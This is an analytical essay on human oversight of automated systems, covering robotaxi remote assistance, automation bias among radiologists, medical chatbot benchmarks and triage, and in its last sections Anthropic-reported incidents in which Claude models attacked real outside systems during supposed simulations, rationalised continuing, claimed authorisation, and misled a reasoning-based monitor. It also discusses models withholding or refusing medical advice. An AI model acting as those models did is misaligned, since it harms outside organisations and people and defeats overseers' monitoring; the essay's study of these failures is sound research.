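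On an ordinary day, cars need help mostly independently of one another, so a company can predict the number of requests and hire enough people to handle them. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour. The average rate of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many people a fleet needs. Average error rates have the same limitation when errors cluster. The connection between the cars and the people helping them can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights.

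Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That view fits the queue of requests, but the software's design produced the requests. Waymo responded by changing the design so that it can notify its cars of a regional outage, and they can then cross junctions with unlit traffic lights without contacting anyone.

Dropping the confirmation checks returns the judgment to the machine, which may be an improvement. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days. If assistants rarely changed a car's decision, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they often stopped a car from making a mistake, dropping the checks makes dark junctions more dangerous. Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful crossings does not show which is true, because it leaves out unsuccessful crossings and does not separate out the cars that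 had help from an assistant.

Waymo declined to tell Markey how often a person's answer changes what the car does, citing trade secrets, but said that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how much a fleet's good record depends on people, or whether there will be enough people to help as the fleet grows. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At the present ratio of one assistant to about 43 cars, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer, since requests per mile have been falling.

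### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

A radiologist has years of training and sees the whole image, advantages that the assistant in Michigan may have lacked. Even so, a machine's suggestion can override the radiologist's own judgment. People's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own evidence is called automation bias.

In the best-known experiment on this in breast imaging, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a standard category of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

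| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong. All three groups of radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. These rates imply that the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of the 40 test images. The suggestions were right on 70%, so this group would have scored higher by accepting all of them.

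The experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have done alone on the 12 images, because every image came with a suggestion. Some of those 12 may just have been hard. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time. Good software does much better than that, and a radiologist in a real clinic would probably learn to distrust software that was wrong so often. But software that is nearly always right gives its users little practice in noticing when it is wrong.

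More recent work suggests that training does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The trial was small. Like the mammography experiment, it had no group working without advice, so it only compares bad advice with good advice.

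### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse a prediction in other ways than accepting it too readily. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether they received the AI's predictions and whether they received the patient's clinical history. The radiologists gave a probability for each disease, which let the researchers compare their reasoning with the correct way to combine the evidence.

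The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them clinical history, which the AI did not have, did. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when its probability was close to 0 or 1, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the lost benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the prediction and their reading as independent, although both came from the same image.

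The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in patients who have the disease, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then flags the image. If the flag were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its flag adds no evidence and the probability is still 40%.

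These findings are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed bad suggestions too readily. A person can give predictions too little weight on average and still give too much weight to the wrong ones. Which error dominates probably depends on how the software presents its output. A reader can simply accept or reject a single category but has to combine a probability with their own assessment.

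Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. ChestLink does something close to this. But the radiologists in the Swedish trial did well with the AI's help, so assistance can work with newer software and a different task.

### Getting out of practice

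A person can only correct a machine, or take over from it, while they still have the skill. The most direct evidence that they may lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.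 Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the doctors may also have been busier. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

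The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than in those done without AI during the same months but less than the 28.4% found before the tool arrived. If lost skill were the whole explanation, it must have outweighed the tool's help even while the tool was on. A change in patients or workload would also explain why both later figures were lower. This is only a hint, because the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be chance.

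A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without it. Until someone does that, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose by using AI. A safety argument depends on the person's skill after years of working with the machine, but most studies measure it at the start.

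### When a second reader helps

Some pairings of people and AI do succeed, including one in German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered about 463,000 women between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women when using it. They chose when to use the system, so some of the difference may come from which images they used it for, although the researchers adjusted for this.

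Part of the system was a safety net that alerted radiologists when the AI rated an image highly suspicious, but only after they had read the image and judged it normal. The safety net produced almost 4,000 alerts and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 19 alerts, which is often enough to make an alert worth a careful second look. Under the older computer-aided detection, even the optimistic estimate was one useful mark among several thousand.

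The order matters because a radiologist who reads the scan first forms an opinion before seeing what the software marked. Suppose that the software misses 10% of cancers, the radiologist alone misses 20%, and the radiologist acts on every cancer that the software marks. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2%. If the radiologist reads second and looks less carefully whenever the software marks nothing, they might miss 70% of the cancers that the software missed, and the two together would miss 7%. That is more than three times as many, even though neither has become worse at detecting cancer alone.

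Reading first does not make the radiologist's errors fully independent of the software's, because some tumours are hard for both to detect. The German system labelled many images as normal before the radiologist opened them, which could encourage the radiologist to read those less carefully. Reading first also does not help if the radiologist refuses to reconsider. And it takes longer than letting the software narrow the search, which may be the reason for buying the software.

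Independent checks are harder to get on the road. The same video of a school bus can mislead both remote assistants who watch it, so adding the second may help less than their separate error rates suggest. A signal from the bus would fail for different reasons than the video. School Bus Fleet describes a product that lets buses send warnings to approaching vehicles, and Koopman suggests using the online services that track buses' positions. With such evidence, the car in Austin would have had grounds to reject the "No".

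## Language models: what knowledge tests say about judgment

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom often act on the answer without showing it to a doctor. Nobody checks the advice, so their safety depends largely on the chatbot's judgment. Much of the published testing measures knowledge instead. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that, in a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients.

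Models do extremely well on such questions. MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where about 60% is enough to pass. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 of these questions in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and it answered 96.2% correctly.

### What exam scores predict about doctors

One might reasonably suspect that a high exam score reflects good judgment, because doctors' exam scores predict how their patients fare. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained doctors' scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) exam with their hospital patients' outcomes. The study covered half a million hospital stays and nearly 7,000 doctors, according to ABIM's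 *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). Patients whose doctors had higher scores were less likely to die or return to hospital. Supervisors' ratings from the end of training, which one might expect to capture judgment better, showed no such link.

ABIM also reports on a later study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its continuing knowledge test. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had an 8% lower death rate in the week after admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died in the bottom group, about 46 would die in the top group.

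These studies are observational, and ABIM has an interest in showing that its exams matter. A similar study, by staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, linked higher licensing exam scores to fewer deaths in hospital. The medical blog The Sheriff of Sodium criticizes that study at length in *Journal Club* (2024).

Even if the link between doctors' exam scores and patient outcomes is real, every doctor in Gray's study had spent years treating patients under supervision before taking the exam. A doctor who scores well may also have paid closer attention on the wards, and that attention may be part of what helps the patients. A language model can acquire the knowledge without that experience, so researchers have to test separately whether its score predicts the quality of its advice.

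### How people generalise from a right answer

People seem to apply this kind of inference to models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, trained a small model to predict the revisions, and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models.

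Their measure gives a model a higher score when people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. It can also give wrong answers extra weight, to represent a cautious user who relies on a model only when very sure of it. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569) for a user who needs to be 50% sure, but lowest (0.379) for one who needs to be 99% sure, behind the far weaker Alpaca (0.392). Seeing a good answer from the larger models led people to trust them on other questions that they got wrong.

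Vafa and colleagues show how a better model can produce worse results when its user overestimates what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it 100 arithmetic questions. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it 100 questions on each of the three subjects. The second model can do everything the first can, but a third of its answers are wrong.

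The differences at the 99% level are small, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. The respondents also saw only one answer before revising their estimates, and they might learn more from longer experience. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem with benchmarks, where models can correctly answer key questions about a concept without understanding it.

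### What an exam question gives away

A 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. An exam question about him would state that the headache was sudden, because that detail points to bleeding around the brain, but would probably leave out what film he was watching. The question's author has already separated the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. The student might just tell a chatbot that his head really hurts and ask what to do, and the chatbot would then have to find out how quickly the pain came on.

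The exam would also list four or five possible answers. A model that would never suggest sending the student to hospital unprompted can still pick "emergency department" from a list. Because one listed answer is always right, the exam doesn't test whether the model would abstain when it lacked the knowledge to answer. With four options and no penalty for errors, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

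More detailed written cases have some of the same weaknesses. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the cases in one well-known triage test include exact symptom durations and well-organised histories, which patients rarely provide. They write that "the cognitive work of triage has already been performed" by whoever wrote the prompt.

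### The same models with and without patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an ordinary person has to give the model the facts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including the student's headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

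| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a language model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

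The models alone were much better at naming a condition than at choosing the level of care, but the marking exaggerates this apparent gap between recall and judgment. A model got credit in the first column for naming any one condition on the doctors' list, but in the second column only for choosing the exact level out of five. If the right answer was an ambulance, advising urgent care counted as wrong, just as advising the patient to stay at home did.

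The fall in the last row is harder to explain away, and the conversations show where it came from. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with over 90% of cases when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and more of it came out later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, and knowing when to ask is a part of judgment that exam questions never require.

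Many people also left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to pick out the right one. This was partly the users' error, but a chatbot with better judgment about which condition to stress would have made the choice easier.

Knowledge tests did not predict these results. The researchers gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while the people using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the patients with a second language model. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well real people did.

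Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old. Current models would probably do much better on the scenarios alone, and may also be better at asking questions. The participants were only playing patients, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots. The lack of a link between exam scores and results with users is more likely to still apply, though someone would have to repeat the experiment to know.

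### Lower scores on harder tests

Newer models often score much lower on more realistic tasks than on exams. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports results for 95 models. The best scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) presents this as a failure in patient care.

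A low score on a harder test does not by itself show poor judgment, because it depends on which tasks lowered the average. An earlier version of *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on 87 tasks. Without worked examples, the best model on each type of task scored 87.6 at deciding whether one statement follows from another, 69.5 at classifying texts and 9.9 at converting clinical terms into standard codes. Few doctors could write those codes from memory, and a model that cannot do so has a gap in its recall but may still have good judgment.

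Five worked examples raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on BRIDGE from 43.8 to 55.5. The examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer the task required, not by improving its clinical judgment. BRIDGE is good evidence that exam scores overstate how well a model can work with hospital records, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot would give a patient dangerous advice.

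*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing judgment. It gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, 29 cases whose details were revealed in stages, as a doctor would learn them. Each model first had to produce a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. It then chose tests, gave a final diagnosis and planned treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao said the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case", which is where a patient's conversation with a chatbot begins.

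The 80% failure rate is much less alarming given how the questions were marked. They asked for every correct option, and an answer failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it would fail about 80% of the questions. Rao's accuracy figures, which evidently give some credit for partly right answers, still show a sizeable gap, with differential diagnosis about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis.

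The study's overall score also makes the models look worse than plain accuracy does. Rao and colleagues plot each model's accuracy in the five domains as the corners of a pentagon and report its area as a share of the largest possible one. If a model is equally accurate in all five domains, its score is that accuracy squared, so 88% becomes 77%. The models' scores ranged from 64% to 78%, and their accuracy from 81% to 90%. Both measures rank the models in almost the same order.

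The remaining gap could reflect weaker judgment at the start of a case, or it could simply be that the start is harder. Doctors also find it easier to name a disease once they have the test results. Rao and colleagues did not compare the models with doctors. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back the newer models.

To separate difficulty from a weakness in judgment, researchers need people and models to take both the easy and the hard parts of the same test. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports such a comparison, using an exam in prenatal diagnosis. On factual questions, the models did at least as well as the physicians, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on the matching questions. On written cases, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. Difficulty alone would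 not explain why the models kept up with the physicians on factual questions but fell behind the chief physician on cases. But the models' overall scores matched or beat those of a mid-career physician, so the result is better evidence of a gap between models and a senior specialist than of one between models and doctors in general.

### What triage tests measure

Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, tests judgment more directly because the model has to choose an action. The earlier finding that ChatGPT Health sent only about 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which produced 960 responses.

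The emergency figure is based on only four clear emergencies among the 60 cases, two versions each of an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers ran each one 16 times, and 33 of the 64 responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Of those 33 responses, 28 were about the asthma attack. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service never recommended care that was too slow.

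Adding test results and vital signs raised accuracy across the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. In emergencies, however, 56.2% of responses recommended care that was too slow when this information was included, compared with 46.9% when it was not. Chance could easily explain the increase, but there was no sign of the improvement we would expect if missing information had caused the slow recommendations. In the asthma case, the service's response mentioned a warning sign in the blood test and then explained it away.

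Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. With the original prompts, which forced the models to choose a letter from A to D, the models recommended care that was too slow in 17% of emergency responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. It was 21% when the models saw the same rewritten messages but had to choose a letter.

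The free answers do not seem to have been three times as dangerous, because every one that counted as too slow had recommended seeing a doctor the same day. In 60% of the free answers, the patient was told to seek more urgent care depending on something they were asked to check or report. That is often good advice, but a single letter cannot express it. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words, but in none of 25 when it had to give a letter.

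A triage score therefore depends on the test format as well as the model, and both formats have drawbacks. Patients read free text, so a test answered with letters may not show whether the advice is clear to them. But free-text answers have to be interpreted, and two language models doing this disagreed on 11.5% of them. A doctor who checked a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, including some that the original scoring would have marked as wrong. The 52% failure rate for ChatGPT Health does not establish a rate for chatbots in general.

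Another test scores the recognition of warning signs separately from the recommendation. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered patients' questions about breathing problems. These are the results for the 50 high-risk responses from each model:

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
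| Recognised all the warning signs | 44 | 39 | 34 |
| Recommended an acceptable level of care | 42 | 36 | 31 |
| Recommended care that was too slow | 4 | 8 | 11 |

These counts give a rough range for j, the chance that a model acts wrongly after recognising the hazard. ChatGPT-5.5 missed at least one sign in six responses and gave an unacceptable recommendation in eight. Between two and eight of those recommendations therefore came after it had recognised every sign, which puts j between 5% and 18%. The same calculation gives 8% to 36% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% to 56% for Grok 4.1. The researchers could narrow these ranges by counting how often each model recognised all the signs and still recommended the wrong care.

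In this test, the model that recognised the most warning signs also gave the best recommendations, as the argument from perception would predict.

### Leaving things out and declining to answer

Multiple-choice exams can't detect one of the most serious errors, failing to mention the right action, because the right action is always on the list. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark designed to detect it. The benchmark uses 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists, and a panel of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

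Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was better than no advice. Frontier models working alone also scored higher than general physicians who had help from an AI model. These results are much better evidence of judgment than an exam score, because the models had to propose actions themselves in response to real and sometimes incomplete records. However, the models only wrote plans, which nobody carried out, and the requests came from doctors, who had already decided what to ask.

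The result for doing nothing matters when a chatbot declines to answer, because refusing is safe only if the patient gets help elsewhere. Someone who hears that the chatbot cannot give medical advice and then goes to bed is in much the same position as a patient whose doctor did nothing. A good refusal would say how urgently the person needs to get medical care, which requires judgment.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a model leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives average scores for ten "golden hour" scenarios (emergencies in which early treatment matters most) and nine harm reduction scenarios (making a risky situation less dangerous).

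| | Golden hour | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2 was second best in the emergencies and second worst on harm reduction, where one of its answers received the maximum score of 4. Its emergency results suggest that it probably doesn't lack medical knowledge in general. It may have withheld practical advice because the subjects were sensitive, which would be a matter of priorities. Researchers could check this by asking for the missing facts in an exam question. If the model supplied them, lack of recall could not explain the omission. Many of these scores come from a single response, so small differences between the models mean little. GPT-5.2 also returned no response to seven of the benchmark's 60 scenarios, and a missing response could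 be a refusal or a technical fault.

### How much a knowledge score is worth

Knowledge tests still have some use. A model that hasn't learned that a sudden severe headache can be a sign of a brain bleed is unlikely to check how suddenly the headache began. One review found a correlation of 0.59 between benchmark and clinical results. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, the model that scores higher on the benchmark will also do better clinically in about 70% of pairs. The benchmark can therefore help in choosing which models to test further, but a hospital that relied on it alone would choose the worse of two models about 30% of the time.

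Vishwanath and colleagues found a much closer relationship. They tested three general models and two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on MedQA and HealthBench. In HealthBench, graders mark written replies against criteria from doctors.

| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
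| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

Across these five systems, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.95. This is some evidence in favour of knowledge tests, because HealthBench covers some matters of judgment, such as emergency referrals and seeking more context. But five systems are very few, and another language model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. OpenAI also made both HealthBench and GPT-5, the system that ranked first.

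On NOHARM, the four clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, made fewer severe errors than the general models, although the general models had scored higher on MedQA. A buyer relying on the MedQA scores would therefore have wrongly expected the general models to give safer advice on NOHARM's cases. The two studies used different versions of the products, and the clinical tools may have improved in between. Another possible explanation is that looking up a guideline leads a tool to include a step it would otherwise have omitted, which helps little on an exam that already lists the step.

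### Vast recall and poor eyesight

Knowledge scores are also a poor guide to what a model can see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities and finds very uneven results. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them. But the tested models' accuracy on counting ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5%, and for 61.8% of the counting questions, no model gave the right answer. Counting was among the six hardest abilities, so these figures do not describe the models' vision in general.

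Perception does matter for a chatbot that accepts pictures. Suppose a patient sends a photograph of a pill organiser and asks whether they have taken today's tablets. The model may know every interaction between the drugs and still miscount the tablets. In the terms used for driverless cars, its m would be high for this task. Neither its medical knowledge nor good judgment about doses would make up for the wrong count.

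Rao and colleagues found that seven of 18 models were more accurate on medical questions with images, such as X-rays and heart tracings, than on those without. But the written cases may have contained much of the answer, or the questions with images may have been easier. Asking the same questions without the images would show how much the models' accuracy depended on them.

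## Language models that noticed the evidence and acted wrongly

Evidence of harm from real systems is scarcer than evidence from written test cases, where bad advice cannot hurt a patient. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from computer security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated.

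### Four tests that reached the real internet

In each test, the model had to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and find a piece of secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic identified the test environment as belonging to an outside company, Irregular.

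| Model | How its written reasoning described the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed |
| Internal research model | A simulated copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into one outside system, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records |
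| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's details |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had far more time to stop than a car that may have a second to brake.

Mythos 5 came across plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. It wrote that a registration page's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading its package to the real repository would be wrong, then decided it was probably in a simulation. Later, when security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

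Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said that 79% of the results probably did. The original model had clearly labelled only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. The original model wasn't asked this question, which probably accounts for some of the difference, but it still misinterpreted most of the results.

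The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and varied the evidence that the target was a real system. Stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

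So the model could respond to the danger, but only when the evidence left almost no room for doubt. Its threshold for stopping seems to have been too high. In another replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead. If attacking a real organisation is a hundred times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop when the chance that the target is real exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Even its lowered estimate gave it reason to stop and check. The model replied that its next step was only to register an account, which was a fair point, but the account was for publishing the package.

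Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of a model recognizing the facts and then choosing wrongly. It wrote that the website and the users in its database were real. It assumed it had permission because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the company's name nearly matched its fictional target's. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the site about two thirds of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

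Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm, which it calls recklessness. It rated Mythos 5 the most worrying of the three models it studied in depth. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and language models did much of the grading, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

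### What the misconfiguration explains

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to the misconfigured test environment. Without that human error, the models could not have reached anyone outside. The error also made the instructions false, so the models initially had good reason to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

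The setup also left the model without a safe way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration made the quit command fail. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. In driverless-car terms, it recognised that it should hand over control but had nobody to hand over to. It still went on to enter a stranger's machine, and almost never raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated to the exercise.

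A different test suggests that correct configuration would not have been enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

### What written reasoning can show

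Much of this evidence comes from the text a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. This text seems to offer a readable record of what the model had registered, which an end-to-end driving network lacks. The text is useful, but it supports some conclusions much better than others.

If a model's reasoning mentions a fact, the model has registered that fact in some form. Opus 4.7 could hardly have written about real users without picking up signs that they were real. If the reasoning omits a fact, that is much weaker evidence that the model missed it, because models do not always write down everything that affects their actions. A written belief may also have little effect on what the model does next. Mythos 5 became far more likely to write that its target might be real, but it went ahead just as often.

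In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

An automated monitor made a similar mistake. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written claim that everything was simulated made the record look harmless. When the monitor was given only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half. But reasoning can also help a monitor. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it had caused.

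Asking the model afterwards also has problems, because the wording of a question changes the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation 75% of the time, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted it. The second question is leading, so the concession shows that the model could work out the problem but not that it had already done so.

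The researchers also tried to read the model's internal activity. Among 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, they found internal signs of "this is real" in 44 (19%). Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations. Editing the evidence and observing how the model acts is more informative than any of these methods, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. But each replay used in this test starts from a record already full of harmful actions, which may make further ones more likely.

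### Flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

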